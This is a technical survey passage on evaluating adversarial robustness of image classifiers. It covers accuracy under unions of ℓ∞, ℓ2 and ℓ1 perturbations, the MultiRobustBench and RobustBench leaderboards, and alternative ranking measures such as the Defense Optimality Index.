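Certified defences gave much weaker guarantees for canaries than for ordinary images. With randomized smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. With CROWN-IBP, the certified training method behind Zhang and colleagues' digit classifier, it was 0.0090 for canaries and 0.0459 for ordinary images. The guarantees held in both cases, as no attack succeeded inside a certified radius.

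To compute the per-example worst case, an evaluator searches for the most harmful perturbation of each image in a fixed test set. In the audit, the evaluator also chooses the images and measures how small a perturbation is enough, so the audit can distinguish training methods with similar robust accuracy. But it can't tighten the bound on a finished model's robust accuracy, because it requires training a new model on altered data. To find the weakest inputs of an existing model, an evaluator can run a strong attack suite at perturbation sizes of 1/255 and 2/255 and list the test images on which any attack succeeds.

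## Testing against different kinds of perturbation

The attacks in AutoAttack all search the same permitted region, for example every change of at most 8/255 in ℓ∞. Adding another ℓ∞ attack can bring the measured score closer to the model's robust accuracy, but it can't change the robust accuracy. If the evaluator also permits changes of up to 12 in ℓ1, the region grows and the true robust accuracy may fall. Evaluators take the per-example worst case in both situations, so the tables look alike. But only a drop after adding an ℓ∞ attack shows that the old figure was too high, because adding the ℓ1 limit makes the test harder.

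### Robust accuracy on a union

Suppose the adversary may pick a change from any of the sets S₁, …, S_k, such as the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits. Robust accuracy on their union is

RA_union(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_k ]

An image that counts here also counts towards robust accuracy on each separate set, so

RA_union ≤ the lowest robust accuracy on any one set

As with several attacks on one perturbation set, union accuracy (the share of images classified correctly under every kind of perturbation) could in principle be far lower than accuracy under any single kind. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, report a CIFAR-10 model with 90.6% clean accuracy and 54.7%, 74.6% and 57.9% accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits. Those figures allow a union accuracy anywhere from 6.0% to 54.7%. It was 53.3%, so attacks under the three limits mostly succeeded on the same images. Tramèr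 and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, had already noticed this pattern and suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the kind of perturbation.

Accuracy on a union of perturbation types can't exceed accuracy on any one of them, which gives a quick check on published tables. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists one transformer with 26.15% under ℓ∞ and 27.71% on a union that includes ℓ∞, which is impossible if both figures come from the same attack runs. The meaning of "union" also needs checking, because *Generalist++* (2025) uses the word for the average of the AutoAttack scores under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. A model with scores of 50% and 70% would get 60% by that definition, but at most 50% by the usual one.

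### Why robustness to one norm doesn't carry over

An ℓ1 limit of 12 lets the adversary move twelve colour values across their whole range and leave the rest unchanged. Training a network only on ℓ∞ perturbations, which are small changes spread across the whole image, does not expose it to such large, isolated changes.

Yan and colleagues trained the same small network in two ways. Trained on ℓ∞ examples alone, it scored 45.81% under ℓ∞ but only 8.05% under ℓ1, and its union accuracy was also 8.05%. Trained on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 examples, it scored 40.84% under ℓ∞, 52.15% under ℓ1 and 40.37% on the union. The mixture therefore lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by about five points and raised union accuracy by about 32. Training on ℓ∞ examples alone doesn't always lead to such low ℓ1 accuracy. A transformer they trained this way scored 32.59% under ℓ1, slightly more than its 30.97% under ℓ∞. For ten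 models from RobustBench, *Auto-ART* reports that the worst case over several norms was on average 23.5 points below the ℓ∞ score, and that ℓ1 attacks consistently reduced accuracy the most in models trained against ℓ∞.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that the conflict can be unavoidable. In their example, each input has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time, and d weak features are random noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label. For instance, d could be 10,000 and η could be 0.02, with the adversary allowed to change either every feature by up to 0.04 (an ℓ∞ limit) or the features by up to 2 in total (an ℓ1 limit).

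A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.04, but an ℓ1 adversary allowed a total change of 2 can apply all of it to that feature and flip it. A classifier that sums the weak features is right about 98% of the time, and the ℓ1 adversary hardly affects it because the sum averages 200. But an ℓ∞ adversary can shift all 10,000 features by 0.04, which moves the sum by 400 and makes the classifier wrong about 98% of the time.

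No other classifier does better on both. After the ℓ∞ attack, a +1 input keeps its strong feature, but its weak features are centred on −0.02. A −1 input has the same distribution after the ℓ1 adversary flips its strong feature. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so it loses as much accuracy on one as it gains on the other, and its error rate averaged over the two norms is at least 50%. Always answering "+1" also gives an average error rate of 50%. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the proof shows that a conflict is possible but not how large it is for photographs.

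### Training for the union

Their CIFAR-10 experiments indicate the size of the trade-off. They used perturbation limits of ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in ℓ1. Networks trained for a single norm reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1, so a network with no trade-off could have scored 66.2% on the union. The best network scored 61.1%, and it was trained on whichever of the two attacks produced the higher loss for each image.

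Robust accuracy was much lower on handwritten digits, at only about 50% on the union of three norms, partly because of gradient masking. Most pixels in these pictures are exactly 0, and the networks learned filters that ignore any value up to the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. These filters block ℓ∞ attacks, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can get past them by raising one pixel far above 0.3. PGD misses these changes because the gradient at 0 is zero, but gradient-free attacks found them. A union score is therefore only as reliable as the attacks on its hardest set, and ℓ1 attacks need particular care. The standard ℓ1 version of PGD changes one value per step, which is so slow that Tramèr and Boneh designed a replacement that changes many at once.

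Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that this kind of training runs a separate attack for each norm, and none of those attacks uses the perturbations that the other limits allow. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) tries one step per norm at every iteration, projects each result back into its own limit, and continues from the one with the highest loss. With limits of ε = 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, the network trained with MSD had 47.0% robust accuracy on the union, compared with 40.6% for training on all three attacks and 34.9% for training on the worst of the three.

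That ranking did not hold in later AutoAttack results listed by Jiang and Singh. These covered the same methods, but with retrained networks and a slightly larger ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. MSD, which had led by 12 points, scored 43.9%, and training on the worst of the three scored 44.0%. Tuning probably explains much of the original gap, since Maini and colleagues had found the older methods very sensitive to training settings.

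Among newer methods, Jiang and Singh's fine-tunes a robust network and penalises it when its predictions differ between two kinds of attack on the same image. *S2O* (2026) adds to their method a penalty on correlations between weights. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives some layers several "experts", each suited to unaltered images or to one norm, and a router that picks one expert per input. The table shows each study's results in percent, with the best union score for Yan and colleagues. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

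| Study | Data | ε in ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Singh 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 90.6 | 54.7 | 74.6 | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 78.75 | 40.98 | 64.64 | 52.77 | 40.64 |
| *S2O* 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| *S2O* 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |
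| Zhang and Wang 2026 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 58.34 | 19.71 | 36.48 | 28.40 | 18.23 |
| Jiang and Singh 2024 | ImageNet | 4/255, 2, 255 | 66.0 | 35.7 | 50.2 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| Zhang and Wang 2026 | ImageNet-100 | 4/255, 2, 75 | 73.58 | 41.96 | 54.34 | 67.62 | 39.65 |

At the usual CIFAR-10 limits (the top two rows), the 2024 result is the highest, though it comes from a much larger network with extra training data. The 59.9% from *S2O* looks better only because its ℓ∞ limit is a quarter as large. Jiang and Singh's fine-tuned network scores 60.1% at those same limits.

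In every row, the union score is within 2.4 points of the lowest single score, so the relative sizes of the limits largely determine which norm sets the result. They can also change how far apart two methods appear. In Jiang and Singh's comparison, E-AT, which trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ examples, scores one point less than training on the worst of the three norms when the limits are 2/255, 0.5 and 12 (55.4% against 56.4%). With limits of 8/255, 1.5 and 12, the ℓ2 set becomes the hardest and the gap grows to ten points (25.5% against 35.6%).

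Zhang and Wang's tests suggest that their union scores are too high. They ran an extra ℓ∞ attack that steers the router towards the ℓ1 expert while trying to fool that expert. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.58%, below the reported union score of 18.23%. If the attack stayed within 8/255 and the figure is for the whole network, union accuracy can't exceed 14.58%. A variant of their ImageNet-100 network, with looser rules for choosing experts, scored 47.53% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack and 15.67% under the steering attack. Zhang and Wang take this as a reason to choose experts carefully, but it also supports including the steering attack in the suite.

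### Beyond norm limits

Norms are a poor measure of some image changes. A rotation of a few degrees alters most pixels by a lot, yet a person barely notices it. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes and against rotations of up to 30° with shifts of up to 3 pixels. Its accuracy was 65.7% on the union, where the adversary chooses one kind of change for each image. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the adversary could combine the two, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted noise. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Accuracy on a union therefore doesn't determine accuracy against combinations.

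*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. Besides attacks limited by the three norms, the types include colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortions, changes to an image's JPEG encoding, and changes limited by a learned measure of how different two images look.

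Raw accuracies are hard to compare across such a list, since 20% may be poor against a mild attack and excellent against a severe one. Dai and colleagues therefore divide by what a specialist achieves. For an attack P, the competitiveness ratio is

CR(P) = 100 × acc(P) / acc*(P)

where acc(P) is the model's accuracy under P and acc*(P) is the accuracy of a small network trained against P itself, averaged over three training runs. If the specialist keeps 60% and the model 45%, the ratio is 75. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over all the attacks, and another by their lowest.

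The best average in *MultiRobustBench* was 67.76, and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so a ratio of 3.30 means that the model got at most 3.3% of images right under its worst attack. With ten classes, a classifier that gave every image the same label would get 10% right under any attack, so its worst-case ratio would be at least 10, higher than that of any model on the leaderboard. Even so, this measure is lenient, because it takes the lowest accuracy under any one attack instead of counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all 180.

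Averages had improved because training against one attack also helps against similar ones. The model with the highest average ratio was trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 examples, and attacks in these three norms make up a third of the list. The lowest ratio depends on a single attack, which may have little in common with anything in training. Elastic distortions were the main problem, and no model averaged more than 38.48 against them. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average ratio over all attacks but reduced the lowest ratio, which was against elastic distortions. Adding a million synthetic training images also raised the average but left the lowest ratio about the same.

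Those models are now several years old. Jiang and Singh later tested their models on CIFAR-10 against six kinds of change that the models hadn't trained on: fog, snow, striped noise, elastic distortion, JPEG changes and changes to a few pixels.

| Training | Average over six attacks | Union |
|---|---|---|
| For common corruptions | 42.7% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ1 | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| Against ℓ2 | 47.5% | 16.2% |
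| Against ℓ∞ | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| Against the worst of three norms | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| Jiang and Singh's method | 50.9% | 26.1% |

Training against several norms helped against these unforeseen attacks, and the best union score is well above guessing. The 2023 finding still stands, because six attacks are a much easier test than 180. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 model that averages about 44% accuracy over 12 kinds of attack but gets about 0.1% on their union.

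That paper studies defences that developers update whenever a new attack appears, instead of trying to foresee every attack. Such a defence needs to be tested again on all the old attacks after each update. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 examples, a single pass through the training data removed much of its ℓ∞ robustness.

### Disagreement over a single number

Tramèr and Boneh say that an average over perturbation types shows the trade-off between them most clearly, but is "not the most appropriate from a security perspective". They prefer the union of the perturbation types for security.

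One extreme attack can determine the union score for every model. For example, adding an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 to the list would keep every CIFAR-10 model's score at 10% or less. Something similar happened on the worst-case leaderboard of *MultiRobustBench*, where the top three ratios were 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47, and few people would choose a model based on those differences.

An average still distinguishes models in such cases, but like the DEEPSEC averages, it doesn't describe any real attacker. It can also hide a complete failure. In Jiang and Singh's test, the network trained for common corruptions averaged 42.7%, even though the JPEG attack fooled it on every image. Dai and colleagues allow for an average weighted by how often attackers use each method, but such weights would be hard to obtain.

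Jiang and Singh's results suggest that the worst case is a poor measure only when the list includes an attack that no model can withstand. On their six attacks, union scores ranged from 0% to 26.1%, while the averages all lay between 42.7% and 50.9%, so the union separated the models better. Dai and colleagues also describe setting a separate requirement for each attack and checking whether the model meets every one, which avoids combining the scores. Because this method gives no ranking, it suits a buyer with known needs better than it suits a leaderboard.

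A poor score outside a defence's stated threat model doesn't refute its score within that model. Yan and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network gets 8.05% under ℓ1, but only a successful ℓ∞ change within 8/255 could lower its 45.81% under ℓ∞. Maini and colleagues likewise note that defences are generally not meant to resist attacks outside their threat model. Jiang and Singh reply, in effect, that real adversaries needn't keep to one norm, and anyone about to deploy the network should care about the 8.05%. Publishing the accuracy on each set with its ε, along with the accuracy over the union of the sets the defence claims to cover, lets readers check the defence's claim and also see how it performs outside that claim. Results for other kinds of change belong beside these figures under their own label.

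## Comparing models on public leaderboards

A leaderboard compares many models under the same attacks and the same perturbation limit, so readers don't have to run the attacks themselves. The usual leaderboard for robust accuracy is RobustBench, which grew out of an earlier list of AutoAttack results.

### How RobustBench scores a model

Croce and colleagues keep a separate ranking for each task. The perturbation limit is 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Other rankings cover common corruptions.

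Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model that tend to mask their gradients: those whose gradients are zero over much of the input space, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation loop on each input. Submitters must share the trained weights and have a public paper describing the model. Croce and colleagues then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a submitter's own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and can delete it if the submitter never shares the weights.

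Two more columns cover models whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. The first flags a model when Square Attack lowers its accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this flag because of the Xiao model, whose score fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. The second column gives the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid evaluation. "Best" means the tightest upper bound, and the leaderboard ranks models by this figure.

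Earlier benchmarks each had only half of this design. RobustML, a website, collected claims about defences and outsiders' attempts to break them. It ran no attacks of its own, and according to Croce and colleagues, outsiders submitted evaluations too rarely to keep it current. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 models, half for CIFAR-10 and half for ImageNet. It accepted every kind of defence, including random ones, and tested some models under threat models that the defences' inventors had never claimed to resist. Croce and colleagues object that it left out some of the best defences and attacks then available. In a few cases it also reported a higher robust accuracy than the model's own paper had, so its attacks must have been weaker.

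### Reading a row

This is the second row of the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ as it stood on RobustBench in April 2026.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 93.60% |
| AutoAttack robust accuracy | 75.28% |
| Best known robust accuracy | 73.10% |
| AutoAttack evaluation potentially unreliable | no |
| Architecture | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 |

Standard accuracy is clean accuracy. A WideResNet-94-16 is a convolutional network 94 layers deep and 16 times as wide as the basic design. MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. According to a note under the row, the two robust accuracies differ because both versions of Auto-PGD did better once the attacker replaced the operation's gradient with a smooth substitute (BPDA).

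The model has the highest AutoAttack score in the ranking, and Bunzel's comparison gives its score, 75.28%, as that of the most robust defended model. The better estimate of its robust accuracy is 73.10%, which puts it below a model with 73.71%.

The warning flag was not raised for this row. Of the 98 defended models in the ranking, 82 have no known score below AutoAttack's, and another 11 have one that is lower by at most 0.13 points. The remaining five fell by between 0.37 and 11.10 points, and the flag caught only the two largest drops. It compares Square Attack with the gradient attacks, so it misses a defence that hampers both. The flag column reads "unknown" for 31 of the older models.

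Several of the large drops have the same cause. Someone added a component to a robust network from the leaderboard, and the AutoAttack score rose. The table shows the results under a better attack. The third row comes from the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-100.

| Component | Network it was added to | Network alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
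| MeanSparse | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component appeared to add between 1 and 5 points of robust accuracy but actually lowered it. The Neural ODE model's AutoAttack score of 71.28% would have put it first in the 2021 ranking by almost five points. When a paper reports robust accuracy only under AutoAttack, readers should check whether the model is a plain adversarially trained network or has an added component.

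The best-known column depends on people submitting their results and is incomplete. Liu and colleagues reported slightly lower scores for many of these models with AutoAE, but none of the notes in the CIFAR-10 ranking credits AutoAE. The ranking also omits their surprising 46.3% for one leading model.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table lists, in order, some of the models that raised the best known robust accuracy at 8/255. The first, the network of Mądry and colleagues, now ranks 79th.

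| Year | Architecture | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | extra real images | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra real images | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | extra real images | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 71.07% |
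| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

The last model is the current leader, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) scored higher in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, with 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. Their models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch use information from all the others. RobustBench did not list these models in April 2026, so they have no best-known score. AutoAttack is usually accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks without added components, such as these, so their lead of 1.26 points over the model of Bartoldson and colleagues is probably real.

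All the models in the table were trained with variants of the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used. Comparing models that differ mainly in one respect can show what made the later ones better.

| What changes | What stays about the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra real images added | WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-106-16 | 1 million synthetic images, 2021 | 56.66% → 64.58% |
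| WideResNet to RaWideResNet | 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 70.69% → 71.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 to the smaller transformer | 50 million synthetic images, 2,000 epochs | 70.69% → 71.31% |
| Smaller to larger transformer | 2,000 epochs | 71.31% → 72.17% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 epochs | larger transformer | 72.17% → 74.97% |

More data and larger networks account for most of the progress. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network trained on those alone overfits to the adversarial examples made from them. Synthetic images from a diffusion model reduce this overfitting without the need to collect more photographs. The robust accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 was 57.14% with no extra data, 64.20% with a million synthetic images, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from a newer diffusion model. Training methods also changed between these models, but the last gain,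 made with half as many images, suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity.

New architectures have contributed less than the title of the transformer paper suggests. At 2,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through as many images as the original training set holds), the smaller transformer beat the WideResNet by 0.62 points with a third as many parameters. The other 3.66 points came from a larger transformer and five times as much training. Transformers also depend more on synthetic data. Under 40-step PGD, the smaller one scored 56.85% without synthetic images and 73.77% with nine for every real image. Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The new one raised a WideResNet's score only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so it doesn't explain the difference between the architectures, though the transformer trained badly without it.

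### Whether the scores can reach 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could take the score. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss under attack (mixed with some loss on clean images), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is what remains when both are infinite. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

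Even with perfect synthetic images, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current in 2024. Their best model took a little over 10²¹, so this prediction extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion, and it applies only to WideResNets trained in one particular way. The curve is therefore better evidence that scaling this method is an inefficient way to gain robustness than that 90% is a hard limit. They also found that some earlier work used compute inefficiently, since a network a third the size of the 2023 WideResNet beat it by about a point with the same training compute.

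Human performance is the stronger evidence for a ceiling. In a small study, the researchers showed participants images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimate that about 10% of these images no longer fit their original label, so people score about 90%. One attacked "horse", for example, no longer looks like a horse to most people. A limit of 8/255 is therefore too large for some CIFAR-10 images. A classifier that matched human perception would be marked wrong on these images, so 73.71% should be compared with about 90% rather than 100%.

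The 90% figure for people is itself an upper bound, because the attack searched for changes that fool a network and the participants only saw the results. An attack that searched directly for changes that fool people might succeed more often.

### ImageNet

The ImageNet scores have risen similarly, but architecture played a larger part. In the list that Croce and colleagues keep in their code repository, a ResNet-50 from 2019 has 29.22% robust accuracy at 4/255, a transformer from 2022 has 47.60%, and the leader, a Swin-L, has 59.68%. Swin-L is a transformer that compares image patches within small windows.

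Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small design changes had a large effect. The most important was replacing the single layer that first cuts the image into patches with a short stack of convolutions. Their "base"-size transformer scores 54.66%, compared with 34.40% for one of the same size from 2022, though part of that gap comes from a better training schedule. Scores also rise with model size. Four versions of their convolutional network, from tiny to large, score 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%.

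The repository's list doesn't include the highest published score. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11 points above the list's leader, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. Most of the training was a low-compute first stage, followed by a short, intensive one.

### One ε, one ranking

The most common complaint about these rankings is that they use a single ε. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions the choice of 8/255. A broader objection is that no single value is enough, because robust accuracy varies with ε.

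The robustness–perturbation curve, which gives robust accuracy at every ε, starts at clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows. RobustBench publishes clean accuracy and one other point on the curve. Two models' curves can cross between or beyond these points, in which case their ranking depends on which ε the evaluator chooses.

Dong and colleagues made this argument in 2019 and published curves instead of single scores. They found that the ranking of two defences under the same attack could change with ε and with the number of attack steps, so they plotted a second curve, of accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. This curve shows how many iterations or queries an attack needs. They consider a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations more resistant than one that does so after 10, although both have a robust accuracy of zero.

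Scionis and colleagues put numbers on the problem. They ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten values of ε and ranked the models at each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. They propose to rank models by the whole curve instead, using a score called the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image x, they find the minimum distance d(x; f) at which each model f in the pool errs, and keep the largest:

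d_def(x) = max over models f of d(x; f)

The curve for these distances is the defence frontier. It describes an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model for that image. Then

DOI(f) = area under the curve of f ÷ area under the defence frontier

In a test set of n images, an image with minimum distance d adds 1/n to the height of the curve from 0 to d, so the area under the curve is the mean minimum distance. The DOI is therefore the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's. Suppose that, on two images, model A has distances of 0.02 and 0.04, model B has 0.06 and 0.01, and the frontier has 0.06 and 0.04. The means are 0.03 for A, 0.035 for B and 0.05 for the frontier, so A's DOI is 60% and B's is 70%. B ranks higher, even though its robust accuracy at ε = 0.015 is 50% and A's is 100%.

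Like any mean distance, the DOI hides how the distances are spread. It avoids choosing one ε by giving equal weight to every ε up to the point where the frontier reaches zero. On CIFAR-10, that range goes well past 8/255, to changes large enough to alter the correct labels of more images. Scionis and colleagues accept that an average over the range doesn't show where a model is strong, and advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters to them. A new model can lower the existing models' DOI by raising the frontier, but it can't change their order because all the scores have the same denominator.

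The table compares the two ways of ranking for eight cases, using their largest suite of attacks. The models are named after their first authors.

| Data and norm | Model | Trained against | Accuracy at the standard ε | Place | DOI | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Rade 2021 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Wang 2023 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Jiang 2023 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
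| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Maini 2020 | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Cui 2024 | ℓ∞ | 67.9% | 1 | 83.8% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Gowal 2021 | ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 3 | 87.7% | 1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Rodríguez-Muñoz 2024 | ℓ∞ | 54.1% | 1 | 75.0% | 4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Singh 2023 | ℓ∞ | 54.0% | 2 | 83.9% | 1 |

The Jiang model rises eleven places under ℓ2 because its accuracy falls slowly as ε grows. The Wang model beats the Maini model by more than 11 points at ε = 0.5, but their accuracy curves cross at a larger ε.

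Most of the changes in ranking under ℓ2 come from models not trained for ℓ2. The four models trained against ℓ2 alone and the Maini model keep the same order among themselves under both methods, except for two that swap places. Those two differ by 0.1 points at ε = 0.5, which is one of the 1,000 images tested. RobustBench mostly compares models under the norm they were trained for, so its ℓ2 ranking is likely to be steadier than the figure of 17 out of 20 suggests. Some changes are also unavoidable, because any ranking by robust accuracy becomes a ranking by clean accuracy as ε approaches 0.

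### Are the ℓ∞ rankings unstable too?

Scionis and colleagues report that all ten ImageNet models move by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking as ε varies. This seems to conflict with their statement that they observed only one ℓ∞ case, a pair of ImageNet models, in which the order flips beyond the standard ε.

The first result counts changes of place across ten values of ε, including values below the standard one, so a pair that swaps at a small ε counts towards it but not towards the second result. Most of the instability could therefore lie below 4/255. There must still be many more crossings than one. When two neighbouring curves cross, each model moves one place, so ten models moving two places each requires at least ten crossings.

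The published scores also imply that there are more cases than the single one counted. On CIFAR-10, the Cui model is more accurate than the Gowal model both on unaltered images (92.16% against 88.74% on the leaderboard) and at a perturbation size of 8/255. But the Gowal model has the larger area under its curve, so it must be more accurate at some other perturbation size, almost certainly one above 8/255. The same reasoning applies to the Rodríguez-Muñoz and Singh models on ImageNet.

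So ℓ∞ curves do cross beyond the standard ε, but this has little practical effect on the best-known ranking. When the 20 CIFAR-10 models are ranked by DOI instead of accuracy at 8/255, no model with a score above zero moves more than two places. The ImageNet ranking changes more at the top, but its first two models differ by only one image out of 1,000 at 4/255, which is too small a difference to show which is more accurate at that limit.

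A leaderboard's choice of norm matters far more than its choice of ε. The Gowal model has the highest DOI under ℓ∞ but ranks 16th out of 20 under ℓ2 and 14th under ℓ1. RobustBench has no rankings for ℓ0 or ℓ1, although Croce and colleagues named both as candidates in 2021, along with combinations of several norms. If two models were trained against the same norm, the one with a clear lead at the standard ε is usually more robust. To compare models trained against different norms, a reader needs the curves in more than one norm.

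### Tuning defences to AutoAttack

Croce and colleagues expected researchers to adjust their defences until AutoAttack could no longer break them, so they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and record the results in the best-known column. They also say they will replace AutoAttack if a better standard suite appears that needs similar compute.

The MeanSparse rows show that AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness, and that the leaderboard can correct the estimate if someone finds a stronger attack. But a row doesn't show how many people have tried to break the model. When the two accuracy columns agree, AutoAttack may be accurate, or nobody may have looked for a stronger attack.

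Attacks can also overfit to the models they are tested on. Researchers used to test new attacks on two well-known robust networks per data set, and the results of the best attacks on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues differed by 0.03 points. RobustBench therefore also distributes the trained weights of most listed models (more than 80 by 2021), so that researchers can test new attacks on many networks.

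Researchers have compared models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years, so they may have selected models that happen to do well on those images. Croce and colleagues attacked the leaderboard's models on other versions of CIFAR-10, including a newly collected test set, and found that models with higher robust accuracy on the original images also did better on these. This is some evidence that the ranking is reliable, but weaker evidence that the exact scores are.

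### What the leaderboard leaves out

Excluding whole families of defence could hide a good idea. A purifier that worked would not be ranked, and researchers who want a place in the ranking may stop working on purifiers. Croce and colleagues concede that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them once a reliable standard test exists for these models. They would rather leave some defences out than publish inflated scores. That choice is justified for now, because the excluded families' scores have often collapsed under adaptive attacks. But readers cannot tell from a model's absence whether it is robust.

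It remains unclear whether resistance to tiny changes matters outside the laboratory. In an example from the repository of Croce and colleagues, an undefended network correctly classifies 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, while three networks with ℓ∞ training get between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Fog lowers contrast across the whole image, which is very different from the noise the three networks trained on.

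Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Averaged over all the common corruptions in the benchmark, the undefended network scores 73.46%, a large network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations scores 82.82%, and its ℓ2 counterpart scores 88.23%. Both trained networks had extra training data, which explains part of the gain. Training against small-norm perturbations therefore often helps with common corruptions too, but networks designed specifically for corruptions do better, scoring up to 92.78%.

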